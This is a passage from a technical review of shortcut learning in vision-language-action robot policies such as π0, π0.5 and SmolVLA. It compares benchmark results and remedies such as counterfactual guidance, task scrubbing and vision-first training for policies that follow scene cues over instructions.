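Two sets of results on coloured digits help separate the effect of the fraction of exceptions from the effect of their number. Nam and colleagues used the full training set of 60,000 images, while Arora and Mazumder (2023), in *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting*, used 3,000. Both trained networks in the ordinary way and tested them on images where colour was no help.

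| Exceptions | Accuracy with 60,000 images | Accuracy with 3,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% (600 exceptions) | 39.5% (30 exceptions) |
| 2% | 62.3% (1,200) | 43.7% (60) |
| 5% | 77.6% (3,000) | 58.7% (150) |

Neither the fraction of exceptions nor their number sets the threshold alone. At the same fraction, the larger dataset always gave better results, but 150 exceptions among 3,000 images did better than 600 among 60,000. The extra images with the usual colours seem to have made the exceptions less effective, which neither the block calculation nor the compression account predicts. The comparison is rough because the two groups ran their experiments separately.

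Sagawa and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed data. They trained a large network on 3.4% of the CelebA photographs, chosen so that all four combinations of hair colour and gender were equally common. Its error on the group it classified worst was 15.1%, compared with more than 60% for large networks trained on all the photographs with extra weight on the rare groups.

With the same weighting, the smallest network had a worst-group error of only 25.6%. It couldn't fit all the training photographs, so it was less able to memorise the rare ones. Without the extra weight, though, networks of every size did badly on the worst group. In simulations with equally common groups, larger models did better than smaller ones, so size is harmful only when the groups are strongly imbalanced.

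VLAs have billions of parameters but are trained on small datasets. A LIBERO suite has 500 demonstrations, so 1% would be five. Each demonstration contains many frames, but they share a background and much of their detail, so a network that recognises one frame can probably recognise the rest. Five crossed demonstrations may therefore act more like five exceptions than several hundred.

For policies with explicit goal inputs, the evidence so far mostly compares data with and without added variety. Fang and colleagues attribute visual shortcuts to datasets that demonstrate only a few tasks in each scene. *CAST* (2025) reports that adding counterfactual labels, which give alternative instructions for existing scenes, doubled a VLA's success rate when distracting objects made several tasks plausible, compared with an otherwise identical VLA trained without them. Comparing two training sets doesn't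 show how many such examples are enough. Finding that threshold would require varying the number of crossed and paired demonstrations independently, repeating the training at several model sizes and durations, and measuring the shortcut rate in new crossed cases. None of the experiments described here has done this for a policy that receives instructions.

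## What do robot policies do when scene and instruction disagree?

Many robot policies carry out the task that the scene suggests and ignore a new instruction. Others respond to the new instruction, but go to the place where the requested object stood in training instead of looking for it. Run-time interventions show that some of these policies have useful information about the goal, but a stronger signal outweighs it.

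### Paired viewpoints, diversity and fragmentation

By training π0 to associate each camera viewpoint with one instruction, Xing and colleagues reproduced on a small scale a problem they had found in Open X-Embodiment. This collection of over a million robot episodes combines datasets that different groups recorded separately. In a simulator, they told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, but all three went to pick up a Coke can. The two tasks came from different component datasets.

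Xing and colleagues measured how varied each component dataset is and how far apart the datasets are. They used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each episode into a list of features. The similarity of two episodes with features *u* and *v* is e^(−*t*‖*u* − *v*‖²), where *t* sets how close two images must be to count as similar. A dataset's diversity is one divided by the average similarity between its own episodes, and the collection's disparity is one divided by the average similarity between episodes from different datasets. The 27 datasets they examined were far less diverse than ordinary image collections and formed separate clusters with little overlap, a combination they call fragmentation.

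They also derived how strongly viewpoint and task are linked in a fragmented collection. For two equally large parts that have no viewpoints or tasks in common, the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task is

4 / (4 + *C*),

where *C* adds up the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within each part. With one task and one viewpoint in each part, *C* is 0 and the link has its maximum strength of 1. Four equally likely tasks in each part would lower it to 0.5, and so would four equally likely viewpoints. But these two changes have different consequences for a policy. With four tasks per part, the viewpoint leaves four possibilities open and the policy needs the instruction. With four viewpoints per part and one task, every viewpoint still determines the task, so the scene route fits the data as well as before. If more viewpoints help in that situation, the reason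 must be something else, such as a varied cue being harder for the network to extract.

In simulation, more viewpoints did help. Xing and colleagues split tasks from LIBERO's Spatial suite into two parts with different viewpoints, object positions and instructions, then tested policies with the viewpoints swapped. Widening the range of viewpoints within each part, or bringing the two ranges closer together, made all three policies tested rely less on the shortcut. More object positions helped the two VLAs but not the third policy, which received no instruction. As the data improved, the policies stopped doing the wrong task before they began to succeed at the right one. But giving each of ten tasks its own viewpoint created new pairings between viewpoint and task, and reduced one VLA's success with swapped viewpoints to zero.

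On the real robot, they tried two remedies and had people score the degree of shortcut learning from 0 upwards:

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success in crossed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairing | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, demonstrated from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The success with the third object is more surprising, because its demonstrations include none of the crossed cases used in the test. They show only that one viewpoint can go with two instructions. In Du's experiment with digits and photographs, a network trained on similarly limited combinations used the second input only to choose between the two answers it had seen with the first. π0 did better, usually carrying out an instruction it had never received from that viewpoint.

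### New instructions in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built the LIBERO-CF benchmark by writing new instructions for LIBERO scenes. Each new task is feasible, but the policy has had little or no training on it in that scene. The four suites cover objects that were previously only background (15 tasks), different target objects (10), new targets in multi-stage tasks (10), and objects absent from the policy's fine-tuning data (15). For each trial, the researchers record whether the gripper touches the requested object and whether the robot completes the requested task. They also record both measures for the task the policy was trained on in that scene. The table gives averages over the four suites, in per cent.

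| Policy | Touches requested object | Touches trained object | Completes requested task | Completes trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

On average, all three policies completed the old task far more often than the new one. But in the suite with background objects, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials and the one from training in 37.1%.

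Fang and colleagues then removed the trained object from those scenes and repeated the instructions. Contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% on average, and success rose from 20% to 40%. The policies were therefore more capable of the new tasks than they had shown. Part of the gain may come from having fewer objects to choose from, which would help even a robot that picked at random.

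A robot can also fail on LIBERO-CF because it has never learned to grasp the requested object. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, reduced this problem by requesting only training objects from LIBERO's Object suite that the robot could see and reach. They tested two VLAs and two world-action models, which also learn to predict future video, and ran both VLAs on real robots too. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot approached each object.

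| Setting | Policy | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Object | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| LIBERO Object | GR00T N1.7 (VLA) | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| LIBERO Object | FastWAM (world-action model) | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LIBERO Object | LingBot-VA (world-action model) | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

The instruction still affected these policies. Replacing it with an unrelated sentence lowered π0.5's success on the original Object tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. A linear classifier could also identify the requested object from the policies' internal activity while the arm was moving toward a different one. But a classifier can find information that the policy hardly uses, so a better test is to strengthen the instruction's effect and see whether the robot's behaviour changes.

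### Amplifying the instruction at run time

Fang and colleagues do this with Counterfactual Action Guidance. At each step, they compute one action with the instruction and one without it, and then combine them:

*a* = *a*_vision + ω(*a*_full − *a*_vision).

The difference in brackets estimates what the instruction contributes. At ω = 1 the formula returns the ordinary policy's action, and a larger ω amplifies that contribution. The experiments used ω = 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and ω = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. The vision-only action can come from the same policy with the instruction removed, which requires no extra training, or from a second network trained without instructions.

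With the second network, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46.3% of LIBERO-CF trials, up from 30.8%, and completed the requested task in 21.7%, up from 13.2%. It completed the old task in 36.2% of trials, down from 60.9%. Guidance doesn't change the original policy's weights, so these results suggest that the policy already had some information about the goal, but that the scene had outweighed it.

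The block task can be used to estimate roughly how strong that information must have been. In a crossed case, let the background contribute *c* to the cued action and the instruction contribute *i* against it. The vision-only output is *c*, the full output is *c* − *i*, and the guided output is *c* − ω*i*. With ω = 1.5, guidance changes the choice only if the instruction already had at least two thirds of the background's strength. In the trials that guidance corrected, the two may therefore have been close in strength. But a real robot replans as it moves, so a small early push towards another object could grow.

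Guidance also failed to help in many trials, and in some it only did harm. When π0 supplied its own vision-only action, its success on the old tasks fell from 45.0% to 27.6%, while its success on the new ones stayed at 9.6%. So a lower rate of shortcuts can mean that the robot has become clumsier. The evidence from the version with a second network has another weakness, because two separately trained networks will differ in more than their use of language.

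Developers commonly prepare image generators for this kind of guidance by randomly leaving out the text during training. When Fang and colleagues did this with π0.5 and then applied guidance, the rate of contact with the requested background objects was only 9.5%, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary policy. This is expected with paired data, because an example without an instruction can only teach the network to infer the task from the scene.

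The real-robot experiment combined guidance with a few demonstrations of the neglected tasks. Each scene had 20 demonstrations of its main task. The table shows the total successes across four neglected tasks, with ten trials each.

| Demonstrations of each neglected task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations helped more than guidance alone, and combining them with guidance worked best. A pretrained VLA can evidently learn from very few exceptions when examples of the main task are also few, although these counts are too small to locate a threshold.

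*Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced Residual Semantic Steering, which uses nearly the same formula. It takes the score without the instruction and adds γ times the difference between the scores with and without it. The full method also trains the policy on many paraphrases of each instruction. Steering alone raised π0's success rate on LIBERO with a blank instruction from 25.2% to 63.4%, which Zhan and colleagues count as greater robustness.

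That result is poor evidence that steering makes a policy follow its instruction. If the instruction is blank, the two scores are equal, so the formula should leave the policy unchanged. The gain must come from some other change, perhaps in training. A policy that does the expected task without any instruction has to infer the task from the scene, so this gain suggests that the policy relies more on the scene. Zhan and colleagues warn that a steered robot may hesitate when told only to "do something", but their figures show π0's success with that instruction rising from 26.3% to 62.5%.

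Results are more favourable in tests where the scene or instruction changes. Zhang and colleagues found that the fully trained version reached the requested object more often than π0.5 did, both after someone had moved the object (78.7% against 62.6%) and after the instruction had changed (58.8% against 44.6%). Because that version was also trained on paraphrases, the comparison doesn't show how much the steering contributed.

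### When the instruction retrieves a place

Amplifying the instruction helps only if the instruction steers the robot toward the right action. This is only partly true for the instruction shortcut in the π models. Zhang and colleagues first exposed the problem by swapping the positions of the requested object and another object while keeping the instruction the same. Five of six VLAs closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

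This test cannot distinguish the two shortcuts, because the scene and the instruction both point to the old location. Giving a new instruction in an unchanged scene can, and it redirected the three π models but not the other three policies. Policies therefore do not always follow the scene over the instruction. The π models followed the instruction when choosing where to move the arm, and the image influenced that choice too little.

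Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe the same tendency in whole movements in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. They changed instructions or object positions in 381 trials with π0.5 and labelled what the robot did. It repeated the original task in 52% of trials, carried out a different task from its training in 15%, followed the changed requirement at least approximately in 27%, and moved without a coherent aim in 4%. GR00T N1.7 behaved similarly. Switches to another trained task were common in LIBERO's Goal suite, where all tasks share a scene, so only the words can have prompted them.

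π0.5 selected a familiar movement but still used the camera to adjust it. When Chen and colleagues shifted the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it. In nine trials they both swapped and shifted two objects, and each time the arm tracked the object now in the target's usual place instead of the one named in the instruction.

Two of these studies seem to disagree about π0.5. Jiang and colleagues found that when the instruction changed in the Object suite, the policy still approached the original object in 86.5% of trials, as it would if it inferred its goal from the scene. Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training. Some of the difference could arise because Jiang and colleagues recorded which object the robot approached, while Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper closed. If the original object stands where the requested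 one stood in training, a policy that goes to the requested object's training location will approach the original object and look as if it inferred its goal from the scene. The studies also tested different combinations of scene and instruction, and nobody has yet used both measures on the same trials.

### Cutting one pathway at a time

A policy that returns to an object's old location may be unable to find the object in the image, or may find it and still go elsewhere. To distinguish these cases, Zhang and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism by which each part of a transformer's input draws on other parts. In PaliGemma, the vision-language model underlying the π models, attention from an object's name moves to the object's new position in the image. This still happens in π0.5 after robot training, with attention at the new position 6.4 times the image average. In π0, attention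 there stays near the average, and this loss was already present before fine-tuning on LIBERO.

Attention alone doesn't prove that π0.5 uses what it finds. Zhang and colleagues therefore blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the action, one at a time:

- In the grounding pathway, the image representations draw on the instruction, and the action module then draws on the image representations.
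- In the direct pathway, the action module draws on the instruction without going through the image.

In 200 trials with moved objects, under a stricter definition of success that excluded lucky matches, the intact π0.5 reached the object 29 times. Blocking the grounding pathway reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct pathway raised it to 64. The instruction therefore helped through the grounding pathway and hurt through the direct one. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct pathway blocked. Both pathways lead to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary training and testing would never reveal the conflict.

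Neither cut helped π0 reach moved objects, which fits its loss of attention to them. So two policies can make the same mistake for different reasons, and a test that records only behaviour would not distinguish those reasons.

These cuts also explain why whole-instruction guidance can backfire. Counterfactual Action Guidance amplifies both pathways together. With the alphabet soup moved, it reduced π0.5's successful reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the other attempts closed on the butter, which stood in the soup's old place. Zhang and colleagues instead adjust each pathway separately. If *v* is the direction in which the flow-matching model is about to change its action, they use

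*v* + 5*v*_g − *v*_d,

where *v*_g is the change in *v* that the grounding pathway causes and *v*_d the change that the direct pathway causes. This raised reaches to moved objects in the Object suite from 22.0% to 52.6%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. It also did better than Counterfactual Action Guidance on the part of LIBERO-CF that requests different objects, with 28.4% against 13.6%.

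The method works only if the grounding pathway carries a useful signal. For barbecue sauce, attention from the name was not much stronger on the right object than on others, and neither correction helped.

### Copying activity from one task into another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested how much five vision-language-action models depend on the prompt when the scene already determines the task. With an empty prompt, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96% of trials on LIBERO's Object suite but only 12% on Goal. π0.5's success rate fell to 31.6% on Object and 5.8% on Goal. When told not to do a task, π0.5 still did it in 29 of 30 trials. Yet a linear classifier could identify the kind of prompt from each model's internal activity with over 99% accuracy.

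Grant and colleagues conclude that language matters only when vision is ambiguous. This is hard to reconcile with SmolVLA's results on the Object suite, where the scene is enough to identify the task. The model succeeded in 89.2% of trials with the right prompt and in none of 500 with an empty one. On easy tasks in another simulator, MetaWorld, a separately trained SmolVLA barely needed the prompt, with a success rate of 85% with it and 82% without it. Empty-prompt results also differ between studies. Fang and colleagues measured 56.6% success for π0.5 on a suite where Grant and colleagues measured 31.6%.

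In their main experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded the activity in two late layers of π0.5's action expert during one task and wrote it over the activity in the same layers during another. By their measure, the arm followed the recorded task's movement 99.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. On a real arm running π0.5, the copied activity produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, while random activity of the same size did so in 1 of 48. After they moved the recorded task's object by 10–15 cm, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

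This shows that those layers specify a movement to particular coordinates, but not that π0.5 normally ignores where things are. Without the copied activity, the same robot went to the moved object. The layers are close to the output, and overwriting them at every step also removes whatever the current image would have contributed.

Changing activity earlier in the network reveals more about how the goal is chosen. Swann and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal interpretable and steerable features in VLA models*, used sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of a few active features. Grant and colleagues report that changing these features in π0.5 could steer which object a real robot chose when the prompt was empty. Zhang and colleagues report that, in the same work, copying image representations from a run with a different instruction could redirect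 the arm to that instruction's target. The image representations therefore contained information about the instruction that could affect the action.

Chen and colleagues did something similar by replacing the whole representation that the action module reads. π0.5 then ended nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of the 200 control trials, but it never completed that task. The replacement included information from the image as well as the instruction, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

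All these interventions act on a trained network. They can show that a signal moves the arm, which a classifier can't, but not why training left the signal weak. Any of the three candidate causes could have weakened it, and guidance would help in each case if some goal information remained in the network.

### Newer policies and scenes with several tasks

The policies in these tests learned mostly from scenes with one task each, which let them infer the task without the instruction. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine recent policies on 75 tasks that share six starting configurations, so the scene alone doesn't identify the task. Knowing the configuration leaves an average of 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.88 bits for the four LIBERO suites together. The researchers scored whether each policy attempted the right task separately from how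 well it performed the task.

After the training, π0.5 did use the instruction. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, its intent score was 92% under training conditions and 15% with an empty instruction. But the score fell to 56% when Guo and colleagues rearranged the objects, to 39% when they recombined familiar words into new instructions, and to 36% when they did both.

In the spatial-relation tasks, rearranging the objects reduced the intent scores of six of the nine policies to zero, including π0, which had scored 98.2%. A confused policy would probably have chosen correctly now and then, so a score of zero suggests that these policies systematically went to the objects' old locations. Having several tasks in each scene prevents a policy from inferring the task from the scene, but it doesn't teach the policy to look for the object if each instruction still goes with one location, as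 in the block task with a fixed layout. Guo and colleagues also tried LangForce and guidance that contrasts outputs with and without the instruction, but neither closed the gap.

The most encouraging results come from *π0.7* (2026), which introduces a later model in the π series and tests it on instructions that contradict patterns in its training data. In that data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and robots moving food between the fridge and the microwave only moved it to the microwave. The researchers asked for the reverse in both tasks and report that π0.7 follows the instructions well enough to overcome the bias. Neither test separates the object from its usual location as Zhang and colleagues' swaps do, and the studies that found these failures in π0 and π0.5 didn't test π0.7.

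## What do changes to training reveal about the cause?

Researchers can separate the three candidate causes by changing one part of training and measuring the shortcut rate again. The table gives predictions for four such changes, assuming that every training scene is still paired with one task. The backbone is the pretrained vision-language model on which developers build a VLA.

| Change to training | If only the data matter | If simplicity bias matters | If gradient starvation matters |
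|---|---|---|---|
| Different backbone | no change | depends on how easily the network can extract cue and instruction | depends on which input lowers the loss first |
| Weaker cue | no change | fewer shortcuts | fewer shortcuts |
| Attention forced onto language | no change | fewer shortcuts if the instruction becomes easier to use than the cue | fewer shortcuts if the instruction now lowers the loss first |
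| Vision first, language later | no change | little change | more shortcuts |

None of these changes makes the data favour either route, so if only the data mattered, the shortcut rate would stay the same. Simplicity bias and gradient starvation predict similar results for the first three changes, because a feature that is easy to extract also tends to lower the loss first. Training on vision first separates the two explanations better, because it lets the scene route remove the error before training includes the instruction, without making the cue any simpler.

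### One set of demonstrations, several policies

Gerigk and colleagues trained seven VLAs on two tasks from LIBERO's Spatial suite, with each task filmed from a different viewpoint. Three were existing models (π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA), and four were variants of SmolVLA. One variant kept SmolVLA's backbone but started with random weights in the action expert, and the other three had a different backbone. They also trained several of these policies on the fixed-layout block task, with the background as the cue. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs, with the largest difference in viewpoint.

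| Policy | Viewpoint cue: success in crossed cases | Viewpoint cue: shortcut rate | Background cue: success in crossed cases | Background cue: shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| π0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| SmolVLA, older backbone | 4 | 45 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA, untrained action expert | 4 | 17 | 0 | 100 |

These policies were trained on the same demonstrations, but their shortcut rates run from 0% to 100%, so the data alone doesn't determine how often a policy takes the shortcut. A backbone's general ability doesn't predict the rate either. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average on standard vision-language benchmarks, but the policy built on it had a low success rate and a high shortcut rate. Among the replacement backbones, PaliGemma, which π0 also uses, led to the most shortcuts.

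Gerigk and colleagues' clearest result concerns the action expert, although they emphasise the choice of backbone. In the block task, SmolVLA never took the shortcut, while the same model with an untrained action expert always did. The two share a backbone, so the difference must come from SmolVLA's earlier training on robot actions. The variants with new backbones probably started with untrained action experts too. If so, the older backbone should be compared with the last row of the table, and that comparison gives only weak evidence for a backbone effect. Both policies took the shortcut every time with the background cue. With the viewpoint cue they differed by 28 points, but runs of the same policy varied by about as much.

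In the block task, SmolVLA succeeded in 98% of trials with the trained pairings. In crossed trials, it did the instructed task 5% of the time, the cued task 0% of the time, and neither task the remaining 95% of the time. The unfamiliar combination may have disrupted its movements, or the two inputs may have favored different actions. A policy can therefore avoid the shortcut without having learned to use the goal input well enough to finish the task.

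### Weakening the cue

In a test on a real two-armed robot, Gerigk and colleagues varied the strength of the cue but kept it perfectly paired with the task. The robot had to put a cup on the left or right target, and they recorded 100 demonstrations of each task. In one condition, the colour of the cup matched the target in every demonstration. In the other, a blue towel was also in the background during one of the tasks.

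| Policy | Cue | Success in crossed cases | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | cup colour | 77.5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | cup colour and towel | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| SmolVLA, older backbone | cup colour | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| SmolVLA, older backbone | cup colour and towel | 0% | 100% |

The cup's colour was enough to identify the task in both conditions, so inferring the goal from the scene fit the training data as well as reading the goal input did. The shortcut rate still rose sharply when the cue became more prominent, as both simplicity bias and gradient starvation predict. However, each row comes from a single training run, and repeated runs in the simulator sometimes differed by tens of points. The towel also adds a second cue while making the first easier to notice, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of size or visibility.

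### Following the cue through the network

To see which route a policy was taking without running the robot, Gerigk and colleagues defined a measure called the action margin. They averaged the final-layer activity from which the policy computes its actions, first for each of the two trained pairings and then for a crossed case. If *h* is the activity in the crossed case, *c*_task the average for the pairing with the same instruction, and *c*_cue the average for the pairing with the same cue, the action margin is

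(‖*h* − *c*_task‖ − ‖*h* − *c*_cue‖) / ‖*c*_task − *c*_cue‖.

The measure runs from −1, when the activity matches the instructed task, to +1, when it matches the cued one. It is unrelated to the margin of a classifier's output. Across 21 combinations of seven models and three viewpoint differences, its rank correlation with the shortcut rate was 0.83, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the combinations identically. The measure needs only the first frame of each episode, so we can usually see the policy's choice before the arm moves.

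The researchers then looked for the source of that choice by blocking attention. One layer at a time, they stopped the action positions from attending to the images, the instruction, the robot's state or one another, and recorded how the action margin changed. In the early layers of π0, SmolVLA and the variant with the older backbone, images pushed the activity towards the cued task. In SmolVLA's later layers, the instruction pushed the activity back towards the instructed task, but in the policies prone to the shortcut this correction was weak or even went the wrong way.

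A third measure, language share, tracks the balance over the course of training. It compares how far the activity moves when only the instruction changes with how far it moves when only the cue changes:

language share = |*S*_L| / (|*S*_L| + |*S*_V|),

where *S*_L is the effect of the instruction and *S*_V the effect of the cue, both measured along the line between the two trained tasks. The linear block network with a background three times as strong as the instruction has a language share of 0.1 throughout training, since the background always contributes nine times as much. In the network with separate hidden units, the share falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.01 at a total margin of 7.

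In the VLAs, language share rose too little during ordinary training or fell. It started higher in the versions of SmolVLA and π0 whose action experts had already trained on robot data, which fits the lower shortcut rates of the pretrained SmolVLA. We would expect the share to fall if the scene route grows faster than the goal route. But a fall doesn't establish gradient starvation, because the share would also fall if the cue's effect grew while the gradient for the instruction stayed the same.

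### Making the cue a moving target

Task scrubbing, the training method that Gerigk and colleagues propose, makes the cue harder to rely on without changing the images or adding crossed demonstrations. It works as follows:

1. A small classifier receives the average of the policy's visual representations and learns to predict which task is under way.
2. The classifier's gradient continues back into the visual part of the policy, but with its sign reversed. The visual weights therefore change in the direction that makes the classifier worse.
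3. The ordinary action loss trains the whole policy at the same time. The total loss is the action loss plus *w* times the classifier's loss, where *w* sets the strength of the scrubbing.

The classifier keeps adapting to the visual representation, which keeps changing to make the classifier fail. If the policy learns to infer the task from one visual pattern, that pattern soon shifts, so the instruction, which stays the same, becomes the more dependable input. The table shows the results after scrubbing, again in per cent.

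| Policy | Viewpoint cue: success in crossed cases | Viewpoint cue: shortcut rate | Background cue: success in crossed cases | Background cue: shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 48 | 0 | 62 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 28 | 28 | 39 | 39 |
| SmolVLA | 73 | 0 | 86 | 0 |
| SmolVLA, older backbone | 64 | 0 | 83 | 0 |
| SmolVLA, untrained action expert | 64 | 0 | 45 | 0 |

With the viewpoint cue, π0's success rate in crossed cases rose from 0% to 48%, and its shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%. Its success rate on the trained pairings hardly changed (70% before, 69% after). SmolVLA was not taking shortcuts even without the cue, but its success rate in crossed cases still rose from 10% to 73%. In the real-robot trials with the towel, the variant with the older backbone went from always taking the shortcut to succeeding in every crossed trial.

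The method was less reliable for π0.5. With the viewpoint cue, the models from two training runs stopped using the shortcut, but the third still used it about 90% of the time. With the background cue, all three models still used the shortcut some of the time, 39% on average. Success on the trained pairings also fell, from 66% to 45% with the viewpoint cue and from 97% to 57% with the background cue, so part of the drop in shortcut use could reflect a general loss of skill.

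Gerigk and colleagues chose *w* separately for each policy and simulated task, based on a single run's success in crossed cases. Like spectral decoupling, the method was therefore tuned with information that a developer with only paired data wouldn't have. It also needs task labels, and they tested it only with two tasks at a time.

The cue remained in the network even after successful scrubbing. During training, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below, as did the accuracy of a second classifier that had no influence on the policy. But linear classifiers trained on the finished policies could still consistently identify the task from the visual representation. The policies had enough visual information to infer the task from the scene, but they mostly used the goal input. This is hard to explain if the data alone determine the outcome, since scrubbing didn't change the pairing of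 scenes and goals in the data. It fits both other explanations, because a pattern that keeps changing is harder to extract and also slower to lower the loss.

### Forcing attention onto language

A simpler remedy would be to reduce the policy's attention to the images. Gerigk and colleagues tested this by including in the loss the average attention from action positions to image positions.

| Policy | Success in crossed cases | Shortcut rate | Success on trained pairings |
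|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| SmolVLA, older backbone | 56% | 0% | 59% |
| π0 | 3% | 68% | 57% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 79% | 50% |

The penalty worked almost as well as scrubbing for the SmolVLA models but failed for the π models. The amount of attention doesn't determine what information passes through it. The backbone can mix information from the images into its representation of the instruction before the action expert reads it, so an action expert that attends mostly to the instruction might still receive information about the viewpoint. The remaining attention to the images could also be enough to carry a cue that only distinguishes two tasks. Gerigk and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

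The paper reports that the penalty raised language share above 90% in every policy, and it attributes π0's failure to attention being an incomplete measure of information flow. But the paper defined language share by the instruction's effect on the activity, not by attention. If the 90% uses that definition, a policy can have a high language share and still usually follow the cue. A rise in language share under task scrubbing would then be weaker evidence that the instruction had come to control the policy's behavior.

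### Training on vision first

In the fixed-layout block task, a linear network trained first on the background alone would have no error left when the instruction was added, so the instruction's weight would stay at zero. If the network had instead trained on both inputs from the start with squared error, the instruction would have contributed 0.1. Vision-first training should therefore make the network rely more on the shortcut.

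*APT* tested this order on VLAs. In the first stage, the action expert learns to predict actions from images alone while the vision-language model stays frozen. The second stage doubles the number of attention layers in the action expert, adds the instruction and trains on the full pretraining data. The resulting policies did better than earlier models on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that changes the test conditions. One test swaps the positions of objects but keeps the instruction, and in another the instruction names a different object in the same scene. The table shows percentage success rates averaged over the four suites.

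| Policy | Positions swapped | Different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 |
| LangForce | 7 | 21 |
| APT, backbone frozen in the second stage | 20 | 18 |
| APT, backbone also trained | 27 | 28 |

LangForce, which rewards a link between instruction and action, did much better than π0.5 when the instruction changed but worse when the objects moved. APT improved on both. But these models differ in architecture and pretraining data, so comparing four versions of the APT policy on a pick-and-place benchmark is more informative.

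| Training | Seen objects | Unseen objects | Unseen containers | Unseen objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, backbone trained | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| One stage, backbone frozen | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Vision first, backbone frozen | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |
| Vision first, backbone trained | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

Vision-first training helped in all eight comparisons, by 6 to 50 points. On a real robot, the APT policy also picked and placed unseen objects in 17 of 20 trials, versus 11 of 20 for π0.5.

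The theoretical argument in *APT* doesn't explain the improvement, because learning the instruction can't lower the loss any more in the second stage than in ordinary training. *APT* argues that if the network ignored the instruction in the second stage, the loss would stay at the vision-only level, so the gradient should push the network to use the instruction. But by the same argument, using the instruction can lower the loss by at most the uncertainty about the goal that remains after seeing the scene, which *APT* assumes is very small.

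Several other explanations are possible, though none has been tested directly. The simplest is that the starvation prediction doesn't apply to these data. Each pick-and-place scene contains four objects and the target is random, so the images at the start of a movement don't show which object to pick up. A policy that uses only vision therefore makes errors that only the instruction can remove. Xu and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark, trained a classifier to guess the instruction from single frames. The remaining uncertainty was 0.072 on this benchmark, compared with 0.0000000016 on LIBERO's Object suite. Even in the *APT* results on LIBERO-PRO, the policy had been trained on more varied data before its final training on LIBERO.

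*APT* favours another possible explanation, that an untrained action expert sends disruptive gradients into the backbone and a first stage with the backbone frozen avoids this. This is probably not the whole explanation, because vision-first training also helped the policies in the table with frozen backbones. The added layers may also matter, because they start training when the instruction is already available and so can specialise in it while the older layers handle movement.

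### Better obedience or better skill?

Vision-first training might also help mainly by teaching the robot to move well, and a success rate can't distinguish this from better use of the instruction. To measure the two more directly, *SCAP* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) changed the object or destination in the instruction while keeping the scene the same, and recorded how often each policy completed the old goal and the new one. The last column gives the new goal's share of all completed goals.

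| Pretraining before the final stage with both inputs | Old goal | New goal | New goal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and instruction together | 32% | 27% | 46% |
| Images only | 35% | 31% | 47% |
| Instruction only | 23% | 35% | 61% |
| Random parts of both hidden | 12% | 56% | 82% |

Training on images first made the robot more successful at both goals but barely changed the balance between them. Simple gradient starvation reasoning predicts that the policy would rely more on the scene, but its reliance on neither the scene nor the goal input increased noticeably. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from improved skill. However, these policies used different data and architectures from those in *APT*, so APT's gains may have a different source.

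The last row supports a form of starvation. Lin and colleagues hide a random 30% of the image and instruction tokens in the first stage, then train on complete inputs. Their analysis uses the same kind of linear competition as the block task. If the background is hidden in some examples, only the instruction can lower the loss there, so its weight keeps growing. Suppose the background is three times as strong as the instruction, and each is visible 70% of the time. Long training with this masking gives both inputs the same contribution:

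1 / (1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.59.

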